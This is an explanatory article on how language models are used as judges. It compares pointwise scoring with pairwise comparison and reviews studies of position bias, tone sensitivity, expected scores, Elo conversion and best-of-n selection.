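# Pairwise and pointwise judging by language models, and the biases of each format

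## Two ways to ask a language model for a judgement

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate another model's output. Judges are useful for text such as cover letters and meeting summaries, which a program can't check against an answer key. Researchers used to pay people to read such output, which is slow and expensive, or count the words it shared with a reference text, which misses most of what makes writing good. A judge is inexpensive, like word counting, and may read more like a person. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly as a model evaluating something against rules, criteria or preferences fixed in advance, with a verdict that may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

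*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges. It described two basic ways to ask for a judgement, grading a single answer and comparing a pair. These are still the ones in use, though the judge models it tested are now obsolete. GPT-4, the strongest of those models, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

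These verdicts are used to rank models on leaderboards, choose among sampled answers and train models. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, ranks models on professional tasks by having frontier models compare their work, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n answers to one prompt and keeps the one the judge ranks highest. In training, the judge's verdicts replace human labels, and the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge favours. A judging error that would misinform readers of a leaderboard can therefore end up in the next model when it occurs in training. The choice of format is partly a matter of convention. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparison is central to collecting preference data, and scoring matters most where someone needs an absolute level, as in grading against a rubric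 (a written list of criteria) or giving feedback to students.

### One example in both formats

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level and why that temperature is lower on a mountain, and wants the answer in at most two sentences. Answer A reads: "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. On a mountain the air pressure is lower, so it starts to boil before it gets that hot." Answer B reads: "Make no mistake, water boils at 100 °C at sea level. On a mountain the air pressure is lower, and that is precisely why it starts to boil before it gets that hot." Both answers give the same facts and keep to the limit, and the only difference is that B is worded more confidently.

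| | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question and one answer | The question and both answers, labelled A and B |
| Instruction | Score the answer from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) for correctness and for keeping to the length limit | Say which answer is better on correctness and on keeping to the length limit: A, B, or C for a tie |
| Output | "6" for answer A and, in a separate call, "6" for answer B | "B" |

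The outputs here are invented, but the prompts follow the outline of those given to the judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). In pointwise scoring, which some papers call absolute scoring or direct assessment, the judge reads one answer alone and rates it on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Either is called a feedback protocol, or simply a format.

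### Written scores and expected scores

A judge that writes "6" has more to offer than a 6. Before a language model writes anything it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the written score is normally just the most probable one. The expected score uses all of them. It is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_{k=1}^{7} k \, P(k)$$

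Suppose a judge scoring answer A gives a 20% probability to a score of 5, 70% to 6 and 10% to 7. The expected score is 5 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.1 = 5.9. For answer B, the probabilities are 10%, 60% and 30%, so the expected score is 6.2. The two answers tie if the judge writes only its most likely score, which is 6 for both, but their expected scores differ. Safety evaluations use the same calculation. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o rate how well a response accords with human values from 0 to 100, and if the judge gives a 60% probability to "30" and 40% to "40", the response gets 34.

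*TrustJudge* (2025) argues that taking the most probable score loses information, because many different distributions map to the same number. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the scores a model writes with the expected scores computed from its full distribution. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's written scores tied on 17% of pairs and those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 35%. On those tied pairs, the expected scores picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time, respectively. Where the written scores did not tie, the two methods were about equally accurate, so the gain came almost entirely from breaking ties. *JudgeMoE* (2026) pools the full distributions of several judges before taking any average.

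The method requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider gives; Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their judges partly for that reason. It is also much less useful if the judge reasons in writing before it scores. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning commits the model to one line of thought and narrows the distribution, so the expected score ends up close to the written one. The extra decimals are also partly noise. In an example from *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), the model received the same query about the quality of a piece of research five times. It wrote 3 each time, but the expected score varied between 3.08 and 3.18, so a gap of 0.1 between two answers could easily be meaningless.

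### Ties, and asking twice

Comparison prompts differ in the replies they allow. Gu and colleagues list a two-option mode, in which the judge must name a winner, a three-option mode that adds a tie, and a four-option mode that separates "both good" from "both bad". The choice matters a lot for the boiling-water answers, because a two-option prompt gives the judge no way to report that they are equally good. Wang and colleagues found that forcing a choice worked best overall. With Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, it reached 74.2% accuracy, against 70.0% for a five-step scale from "much better" to "much worse". But every pair in RewardBench has a labelled winner, so a tie can never be fully right on that test, and the result doesn't show which format works best for pairs that may really be equal.

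Comparison also requires putting one answer first in the prompt, and judges often favour an answer because of its position (position bias). The usual remedy is the order swap, which means running the comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order, and combining the two verdicts. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cautious rule under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and anything else counts as a tie. They also suggested randomising the order, as Artificial Analysis does. Randomising evens out the bias on average over many comparisons but does not remove it from any single one.

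Another way to use the swap is to average the judge's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The cautious rule records a win for A and a win for B, which makes a tie. The averaged probability for A is 65%, so A wins. In a test by Wang and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B and a tie option, combining the two runs before choosing a verdict, rather than after, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Even when a judge's verdict depends on the order, it often favours one answer more strongly than the other. The drawback is that averaging can declare a winner when the judge has no clear preference. The squared error of the verdicts rose from 0.240 to 0.265, although it did not rise when the researchers kept the averaged probability itself as the output.

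### From scores to preferences, and back to a scale

Pointwise scores can be converted into pairwise preferences and vice versa, and most studies that compare the two formats depend on this. Converting scores into preferences is trivial. Scores of 6 and 5 imply a preference for the first answer, and scores of 6 and 6 imply a tie. The conversion loses the margin, so 7 against 1 becomes a single win, just as 6 against 5 does.

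Getting from comparisons to a scale takes a model of how wins come about. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. It gives every competitor $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that only the difference in strength matters:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

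Fitting the model means finding the strengths under which the observed wins and losses are most probable. With two competitors one can do it by hand. If $i$ wins 75% of the comparisons, its odds are 3 to 1, and the gap $\theta_i - \theta_j$ is the logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or 1.10. Leaderboards usually report the gap in Elo points, a unit from chess, which multiplies it by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7). The 75% win rate is then worth about 191 points. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) gives the formula in the form chess players know, with powers of ten:

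$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Putting in a rating difference of 191 returns 75%.

The model is most useful when there are many competitors, because it can predict results for pairs that have never met. If $i$ beats $j$ at odds of 3 to 1 and $j$ beats $k$ at 3 to 1, it predicts that $i$ beats $k$ at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. This avoids a great deal of judging, since 100 language models make 4,950 possible pairs. But it relies on the strong assumption that a single set of strengths can account for all the verdicts. No set of strengths can do so if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

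Ties normally count as half a win for each side, as they do in the ratings Artificial Analysis computes for professional tasks, so 60 wins, 30 ties and 10 losses count the same as 75 wins and 25 losses. The scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model's rating changes no prediction, so the company fixes one model at 1600 and measures the rest from there. A reader can work out from a 191-point lead how often one model is expected to win, but not whether either model is good. For another of its benchmarks, which simulates office projects, the company uses both formats. Judges check single submissions against pass/fail criteria and compare pairs for quality of analysis and presentation. The company then converts the pass rates into synthetic matches so that both kinds of result fit on one Elo scale.

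Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, measured the error that comes from discarding the margin of each win. Their judges saw both answers in one prompt but graded each from 1 to 10 on six criteria, a format sometimes called pairwise scoring. When the researchers reduced the score differences to wins, ties and losses, eight different judges ranked 55 models much as human voters had, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. But the distances between models were off by 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points on average, depending on the judge, because narrow wins over close rivals counted as much as large ones. The researchers then converted each score difference $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-\beta s})$, with $\beta$ fitted to the data, and gave the Bradley-Terry model that number instead of a win, tie or loss. If $\beta$ were 1, a one-point lead would count as a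 73% win and a three-point lead as a 95% win. The average error fell to 17.9 points.

### Noise, bias and resolution

A verdict can go wrong in several ways, and the remedy for one does little for another.

Random noise is variation between identical runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran each comparison 50 times on 29 tasks, with two small OpenAI models as judges and pairs of answers chosen to be close. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for a few pairs the verdicts split almost evenly. Since the order of the answers also varied at random between runs, some of this disagreement may be position bias rather than chance. A majority vote over repeated runs reduces the noise, and here 11 runs were enough, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Yagubyan calls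 the 13.6% a "flip rate", but Tripathi and colleagues use that term for the share of preferences that switch after someone has altered one of the answers. Clearer names are "repeat disagreement" for Yagubyan's measure and "reversal rate" for Tripathi and colleagues'.

Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction. A judge that favors confident prose will pick the more confident answer in repeated runs, and a majority vote only makes the mistake look more certain. Swapping the order of the answers helps with position bias because the researcher can move an answer from first place to second, but it doesn't help with tone bias because the answer's tone stays the same in either position.

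A judge lacks resolution when it fails to register a real difference between answers. Even a consistent and unbiased judge may give a 6 to two answers of unequal quality. A longer scale doesn't necessarily help. When Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values. The problem is clearest in best-of-n selection. Landesberg imagines four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties all four, the system has to choose at random, which gives an average quality of about 0.74 instead of the 0.90 available from the best answer.

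### What the two camps disagree about

Both camps accept that comparison is the more sensitive format, but they disagree about whether the differences it picks up are differences in quality. Tripathi and colleagues, who favour scoring, argue that putting two answers side by side amplifies small and often irrelevant features such as tone, a failure they call distracted evaluation. On their view, the pair of sixes for the boiling-water answers is correct and the verdict "B" is the error. Landesberg starts from pairs on which the scores tie although one answer is better, and reports that a direct comparison usually finds the better one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) similarly describes comparisons as generally more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement. The boiling-water example is easy only because its two answers were written to be equal. With real answers, one cannot tell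 from the verdict alone whether a tie means equal quality or a difference the judge missed, or whether a clear preference rests on merit or on tone. Some of the apparent advantage of comparison may also have little to do with sensitivity. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) checked judges against human scores for research papers and found that the advantage came from where the papers landed on the scale, not from how they were ranked, and that it disappeared after recalibration.

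## The case for scoring one answer at a time

Tripathi and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether a judge responds to merit or to tone, using pairs of answers whose merit was already known. They had a language model change the style of an answer but not its substance, then recorded how often the judge's verdict changed under each format. In the main experiment, pairwise verdicts changed nearly four times as often as pointwise scores. This is the best evidence for pointwise scoring, though some of it depends on whether the rewriting left the substance unchanged.

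### What counts as a distraction

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an answer and $p$ the primary criterion, which is whatever the instructions tell the judge to assess. Let $y_f$ be the same answer with a distractor feature $f$ added, and let $R$ be the judge's evaluation. The judge shows distracted evaluation if

$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p) \quad \text{where} \quad p(y) = p(y_f)$$

The condition on the right means that both versions are equally good on the criterion. In the boiling-water example, $p$ is correctness and keeping to two sentences, $f$ is the confident wording, answer A is $y$, and answer B is $y_f$. The notation suits a score better than a comparison, because a comparison always involves two answers. For a comparison, the test is whether replacing $y$ with $y_f$ changes the verdict on the pair.

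A harder version of the test uses answers of unequal quality. The distractor goes into the worse answer only, and the judge fails if it then prefers that answer to the better one:

$$R(y_{high} \mid x, p) < R(y_{low+f} \mid x, p)$$

The first definition is strict because it counts any change, even a random one. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses a looser definition, which requires an unbiased judge to satisfy $\mathbb{E}[s(\mathcal{T}(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$, where $s$ is the judge's score and $\mathcal{T}$ is a change of surface style that preserves content and logic. The scores must agree on average but may vary from case to case. If a rewrite raises some scores and lowers others but leaves the average unchanged, the judge counts as distracted under the first definition but only noisy under the second.

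Tripathi and colleagues chose three distractors: assertiveness, prolixity and sycophancy. For assertiveness, they requested a confident, persuasive rewrite that left no room for doubt. For prolixity, they requested dense, academic prose, as if one expert were writing to another, and for sycophancy, extreme courtesy and encouragement. In every prompt, they told the rewriter to keep all facts and figures and not to correct mistakes. One original answer gives 15 as the number of people who got on a bus, but the correct number is 38. The assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." The prolix version reaches the same wrong number "upon meticulous examination of the conditions delineated", and the sycophantic one begins by thanking the user for an interesting problem.

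### Restyling the answer that lost

The main experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in fields from writing to mathematics, with answers from six 2023 models ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. The judge first compared two original answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then restyled the losing answer, and the judge compared the pair again. If the judge now preferred the restyled answer, the researchers counted a reversal. A judge that stuck to a bad decision counted as steady, because the experiment did not measure whether the first verdict was right.

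The judges were four open-weight models, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and combined the probabilities of "A", "B" and "tie", so position bias is not an obvious explanation for the results. Each judge also scored the answers separately on a scale of 1 to 7. The table gives the percentage of preferences that reversed.

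| Judge | Assertive, pointwise | Assertive, pairwise | Prolix, pointwise | Prolix, pairwise | Sycophantic, pointwise | Sycophantic, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.5 | 33.3 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 10.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.0 | 42.5 | 12.0 | 39.0 | 7.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.0 | 41.0 | 9.0 | 35.5 | 10.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 35.2 | 10.2 | 36.0 |
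| Average | 9.0 | 35.5 | 9.3 | 35.2 | 9.7 | 34.9 |

Even the lowest pairwise figure, 25.5%, is more than twice the highest pointwise one, 12.0%. Using a bigger judge did not consistently reduce reversals. On average across the three distractors, the larger Llama reversed more of its comparisons than the smaller one (37.8% against 32.8%), while the larger Qwen reversed fewer (32.3% against 38.0%).

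Style may not have caused all of these reversals. The researchers restyled only the losing answers. Some pairs are so close that almost any rewording might reverse the verdict, and this design counts every reversal as a win for the distractor. Restyling the winners as well would have helped to separate a preference for style from this instability. If judges favour an assertive tone, a winner rewritten in that tone should almost never lose, whereas if they are only unstable, restyled winners should lose about as often as restyled losers win. The 35% probably reflects both a preference for certain styles and a general sensitivity to wording.

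The averages in the bottom row also support this. Assertive, long-winded and sycophantic prose have little in common, yet they reversed 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9% of comparisons. Such similar rates suggest a shared cause, possibly the rewording itself. This is only weak evidence, because individual judges reacted differently to the three styles. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, reversed 25.5% of its comparisons for assertive answers and 36.0% for sycophantic ones.

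### Answers that are equal by design

Nobody can prove that two answers to an open-ended question are equally good, so for the second experiment the researchers built a set of 400 prompts on which a program could check the criterion. They adapted the prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions. Each prompt has a question and three formatting rules. One prompt asks how to pay taxes and requires exactly three paragraphs, the words "calculate", "file" and "conclusion", and bullet points in one paragraph. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules and then produced the restyled versions.

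The judges' instructions were narrow. They were to assess only how well an answer followed the formatting rules, to ignore its length and, when comparing, to pick "C" if the two were equally good. If both answers follow every rule, a tie is the right verdict. These are the percentages of pairs that tied:

| Format | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 84.6 | 93.2 | 86.5 | 88.0 |
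| Pairwise | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

Including a tie option in a comparison prompt is evidently not enough to make these judges declare ties. When they named a winner, they tended to choose the restyled answer. An assertive style worked best on the larger judges, and the smaller ones often favoured wordiness.

The pointwise figures are harder to interpret. The researchers define a tie as two identical scores, but they also describe computing expected scores, which hardly ever match exactly. Ties this frequent must therefore come from whole or rounded scores. A judge that used very few of its seven numbers would also produce frequent ties, much as Landesberg found that GPT-5 tied 67% of pairs on a 100-point scale.

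The answers in a pair may not always have been equal either. One prompt was a question about whether the Arctic is cold for most of the year, with an instruction not to use the words "yes" and "no". The assertive answer, which the paper presents as equally compliant, uses "no" in both "no place for the faint of heart" and "NO REAL WARMTH". A strict judge should have preferred the plain answer, so choosing the assertive one would be a worse mistake than the researchers assumed, and giving both the same score would also be a mistake. A single example can't show how often this happened, but it does show that a rewriter told to change only the tone can break a rule by accident.

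### Breaking the rules with confidence

The third experiment is the most convincing of the four. The researchers used the same kind of prompt but deliberately wrote worse answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules. They then made the bad answers more assertive and left the good answer unchanged. The two larger judges had to pick the answer that followed the rules better, or score each one. It doesn't matter whether the restyled answer reads better, because the judge's instructions concern only the formatting.

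Without the assertive wording, judges usually identified the good answer in both formats, and more reliably when the bad answer broke more rules. With the assertive wording, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same. The pairwise drop was largest when the bad answer broke one or two rules, and smaller when the difference in quality was greater.

This result also partly addresses the worry about ties. A judge that gives every answer a 6 can look robust in the second experiment, but it fails here, where it has to score the good answer higher. At least for broken formatting rules, the scores reflected a real difference between answers, and tone did not affect them.

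The rewriting was imperfect in this experiment as well. One advertisement for a camera, for example, had to include the word "innovative". The version with two broken rules includes it, but its assertive counterpart uses "revolutionary" instead. If that was common, the assertive answers were often worse than the ones they replaced. In that case, the pairwise judges did even worse than the results suggest, but the pointwise test was easier, since a bad answer that gets worse is easier to mark down.

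### A leaderboard after restyling

Many leaderboards rank models by comparing their answers in pairs, so a developer could try to raise its model's rank by changing the model's tone. To test this, the researchers computed two sets of Elo ratings for the six MT-Bench models, one from a judge's comparisons and one from its scores, which they converted into synthetic matches. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and recomputed both sets of ratings.

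The bottom three models under pairwise comparison, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, all climbed considerably, while the bottom three under pointwise scoring moved much less. Since the restyled answers were supposed to contain the same facts and mistakes, Tripathi and colleagues conclude that a developer can game a pairwise leaderboard by optimising tone.

Reversal rates of this size matter a lot for a ranking. Suppose a model wins 20% of its comparisons with a rival and loses the rest, which puts it 241 Elo points behind. If restyling reverses 35% of its losses and none of its wins, it wins 48% of the time and trails by only 14 points. If restyling reverses 9% of the losses instead, it wins 27% of the time and trails by 171 points. The 20% win rate is invented, but the reversal rates are the averages from the first experiment.

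The bottom three models on the pointwise leaderboard, however, were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six models by most accounts, including the human votes collected for MT-Bench, but it ranked below Alpaca-13B, a small model built on LLaMA. The pointwise ranking can therefore be wrong even if it is stable. This ranking also meant that the researchers restyled different models under the two formats, so the changes in rank are not strictly comparable. The result is good evidence that tone can change a pairwise ranking, but much weaker evidence that anyone should trust the pointwise one.

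### Why comparison might be easier to distract

Tripathi and colleagues attribute their results to the structure of the task. A judge that sees one answer can only measure it against the criterion, while a judge that sees two has to find a difference between them. If the two answers are equal on the criterion, the remaining differences are in tone, length and vocabulary. The researchers think this problem is worst when the pairs in a dataset are close in quality, where a comparison can "fabricate distinctions and impose arbitrary rankings". They suggest that small judges rely on length and confidence as stand-ins for quality, and that large ones may be more sensitive to subtle cues such as flattery.

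None of the four experiments tests this mechanism directly, but other work is consistent with it. Jeong, Park and colleagues, in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that comparison strengthens judges' preference for verbose and authoritative answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had judges compare summaries of news articles that were nearly equal in length and very similar in content. The judges often chose by position, which the researchers interpreted as a fallback when the summaries differ little in quality. But the pairs on which a judge's choice changed when the order was swapped were barely more alike than the pairs on which it stayed the same, which fits this explanation less well. If small differences in quality are the cause, the similarity of two texts is a poor guide to how close they are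 in quality.

Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring for instruction-following and correctness, where the judge can check an answer against a standard, and advise against comparison for data in which most preferences are weak. They also note that a judge that never sees an alternative may miss subtle differences, and that different judges may use the same scale differently. They want future work to reduce these weaknesses while keeping scoring's resistance to style.

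### The missing neutral rewrite

The paper reports no control in which o3-mini rewrote an answer without changing its tone. This matters because a language model asked to change one thing tends to change others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *RATE* with reward models, which are trained to give an answer a numerical score. They took film reviews that began with a vowel, put typos into 30% of the words, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to no longer begin with a vowel. The reward for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the whole gain had come from the spelling. The first rewrite alone would have wrongly suggested that the reward model dislikes reviews that start with a vowel.

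Their solution is to rewrite twice. Instead of comparing the rewrite with the original, they compare it with a rewrite of the rewrite, so that both texts have been through the same editor. For an answer made assertive, the effect of the tone would be

$$\delta = R(\text{assertive rewrite}) - R(\text{assertive rewrite turned back into plain prose})$$

This removes the side effects on average if they are the same in both directions and simply add to the rest of the score. In the vowel experiment, the effect measured this way stayed near zero no matter how many typos the researchers added, while a single rewrite produced a false effect that grew with the number of typos. The same method would work for a judge's reversal rate. If the plain rewrites reversed 20% of comparisons, only the remaining 15 percentage points could be due to assertiveness.

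The lack of this control weakens the MT-Bench result most. o3-mini, which restyled the answers, was far stronger than LLaMA-13B or Alpaca-13B and may have fixed clumsy sentences as it worked. If so, some of the restyled answers really were better, which means the comparisons changed correctly and the unchanged scores failed to reflect an improvement. The assertive prompt also included an instruction to demonstrate "deep expertise", which goes beyond tone.

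The printed examples suggest that this happened to some extent. One question asks what position a runner is in after overtaking the second person in a race. The original answer is first place, but the runner is actually in second. The assertive version is still wrong, but it includes what looks like a reason: "by overtaking the second competitor, you secure the leading position". A judge that can't solve the puzzle might reasonably prefer an answer with an explanation.

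*Style over Substance?* (2026) gives one indication of how far polish alone moves a judge. It rewrote research papers in more and less native-sounding English and submitted both versions to AI reviewers. The rewrites were light, with 57% to 80% of the matched sentences identical to the originals. With the default prompt, the reviewers favoured the native version in 17% of cases, the non-native one in 21%, and neither in 62%, and gave both an average score of 4.3. When the prompt told them to take linguistic style into account, they favoured the native version in 44% of cases and the non-native one in 10%. So the reviewers could respond to the quality of the English but mostly ignored it when the prompt didn't ask about it. That makes it a little less likely that better grammar explains the 35%. But o3-mini edited much more heavily in the printed examples, reworking most of each short answer.

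The objection has little force against the experiment with broken formatting rules, because an answer that omits a required keyword breaks the rules however good its grammar is. A judge told to look only at formatting makes a mistake if it prefers the answer with worse formatting, whatever the reason. Without a control, the experiment can't show whether the reason was the answer's confidence or its general fluency.

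### Which judges, and which criterion

All four judges date from 2024, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models because they lacked access to the probabilities, because GPT models had written or modified the test answers, and because those models showed a strong position bias. Yagubyan provides some evidence on two small GPT models. The scores that GPT-4o-mini gave to the two answers in each pair differed by an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, and those of GPT-4.1-mini by 0.36. Neither difference was statistically significant, yet both judges still picked winners when asked to compare, and their picks were often unstable when the scores were nearly equal. The fabricated-distinctions explanation predicts this pattern. But the significance test checks whether the first answers score higher than the second ones over all the tasks, so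 it could miss real differences that favor the first answer on some tasks and the second on others. Yagubyan also didn't restyle any answers, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of tone.

The study did not test judges that reason in writing before the verdict. The prompts told the judges to go through the formatting rules one by one, but the researchers took the verdicts from the probabilities of the answer letters or scores. They leave written reasoning to future work. It could plausibly make a large difference here, because a judge that has written that both answers pass all three rules may be less likely to name a winner.

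Zarei and colleagues tested something close to this with newer judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. They had the judge assess the summaries criterion by criterion and reflect before choosing, and let it answer "Equal". Together, these changes cut the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries by 44% to 65%, across four judges and two prompt layouts. If tone, like position, affects the verdict when the judge finds no difference in quality, the same changes might also reduce the 35%. This is a guess, because a judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still favour the more confident answer each time.

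The last limit is that the researchers tested only one criterion, instruction-following. They suggest trying factual accuracy and reasoning next. Formatting rules are a convenient choice because tone clearly has no bearing on whether an answer has three paragraphs, but its irrelevance is less clear for other criteria. A cover letter should sound confident, and some of the writing questions in MT-Bench may reward an assertive style for good reason. On a factual question, an assertive tone can instead justify a lower score. A wrong answer presented as indisputable is arguably worse than one that only states the wrong number, so giving both the same score would be too generous to the first.

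## The case for comparing two answers

If answers with tied scores differ in quality, the ties do the most harm in best-of-n selection, where the system has to keep one answer. Landesberg measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors question anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Each prompt came with four serious answers from Llama models, three from a 70-billion-parameter version and one from a 405-billion-parameter version. A judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the highest score won.

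The main measure is the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

$$\text{captured gain} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Random picks capture 0% of the possible gain, and perfect picks capture 100%. Landesberg gives an example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that can only narrow the choice to the first two gets 0.80 on average, compared with 0.74 for random picks, so it captures about 37% of the gain. In the experiment, the judge captured 21.0% of the gain. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about 25% by chance.

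### Why the overall correlation misleads

This judge's scores have a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, the quality scores that Landesberg treats as the truth. That correlation covers all the answers to all the prompts, and much of it reflects agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers. Judges are usually checked with this overall correlation, and 0.47 looks acceptable.

In a small invented example, an easy prompt has two answers with true qualities of 0.90 and 0.85, and a hard prompt has two with true qualities of 0.40 and 0.35. A judge scores the first pair 85 and 90 and the second pair 35 and 40. Across the four answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is 0.98, yet the judge prefers the worse answer for both prompts.

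Landesberg separates the two kinds of agreement by splitting each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $i$ is the answer. All the candidates share the same $\mu$, so selection depends only on the deviations $\varepsilon$. In the experiment, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference labels and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The correlation between the judge's deviations and those of the labels was only 0.27.

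Easy test cases inflate the overall figure further. Each prompt also had a fifth answer, which a model had deliberately written badly. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the captured gain to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart.

Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem either, because any correction that preserves their order leaves the same answer on top and tied answers tied. When Landesberg applied such a correction to five judges, the overall correlation rose by 23% on average, while the captured gain fell by 0.3 percentage points.

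### The same pairs in both formats

Landesberg next tested whether the judge had information about the answers that its scores didn't capture. For 7,000 pairs of answers, the paper compares the preferences implied by separate scores with the verdicts from direct comparison.

| | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the labels when the judge picks a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
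| Agreement with the labels, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Captured gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from pairs on which the scores tied. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the labels marked one answer as better. The comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. They make up about 60% of all pairs, so raising accuracy on them from a coin flip to 78.5% accounts for roughly 17 of the 20 percentage points in the third row.

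The judge's accuracy on the tied pairs also rose with the difference in quality, from 66.3% where the labels differed only slightly to 94.1% where they differed a lot. If the comparisons had rested on irrelevant details, accuracy should not have risen so steeply.

Two features of the test make comparison look somewhat better than it is. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer is deliberately bad, and these raise the captured gain. The comparison prompt also allowed a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable. The judge declared a tie on 3.9% of the pairs, but the labels tied on at least 7%. The judge must therefore have named a winner in some pairs with tied labels, a habit that Tripathi and colleagues criticise.

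### Four answers instead of two

A judge can choose between two candidates with one comparison, but comparing every pair among four takes six, and the verdicts must then be combined. Landesberg tried several ways of combining them, with conflicting results. The last two columns of the table show the captured gain.

| Test | Judge | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
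| Four answers, incomplete comparisons, 3,741 prompts | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Four answers, all six comparisons, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Four answers, all six comparisons, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The second test reused existing comparisons and ranked the answers by their wins. Hardly any prompt had all six comparisons, so some answers had more chances to win than others, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory. The last two tests are fairer because every answer was compared with every other, and in both, comparison did worse than scoring. It was also more expensive. With GPT-4.1-mini, the six comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens (the units of text providers bill for) as the four scores, and with GPT-5 they used about twice as many.

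These fairer tests are small. With 40 prompts, a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be chance, and the paper gives no margins of error for either result. Still, these tests are the only complete tests of best-of-4 selection in the paper, and they don't support using comparison there. Landesberg concludes that comparison helps only if the individual verdicts are accurate enough for the task and the budget.

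### Rounding the scores

Landesberg attributes much of the trouble with scores to their coarseness. To test this, Landesberg rounded the scores to a 20-step scale and repeated the selection, and the captured gain stayed at 20.7%. Rounding also changed almost nothing on three other datasets, which covered mathematics and general assistance. Landesberg infers that coarse scores are not the whole explanation.

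The test can't show what would happen with finer scores, because rounding to 20 steps has little effect if the judge already uses about 20 values. A simulation in the same paper is more informative. With the judge's noise held fixed, a continuous scale captured 57.6% of the gain, a 20-step scale 54.9% and a five-step scale 40.8%, which suggests that 20 steps should be nearly enough.

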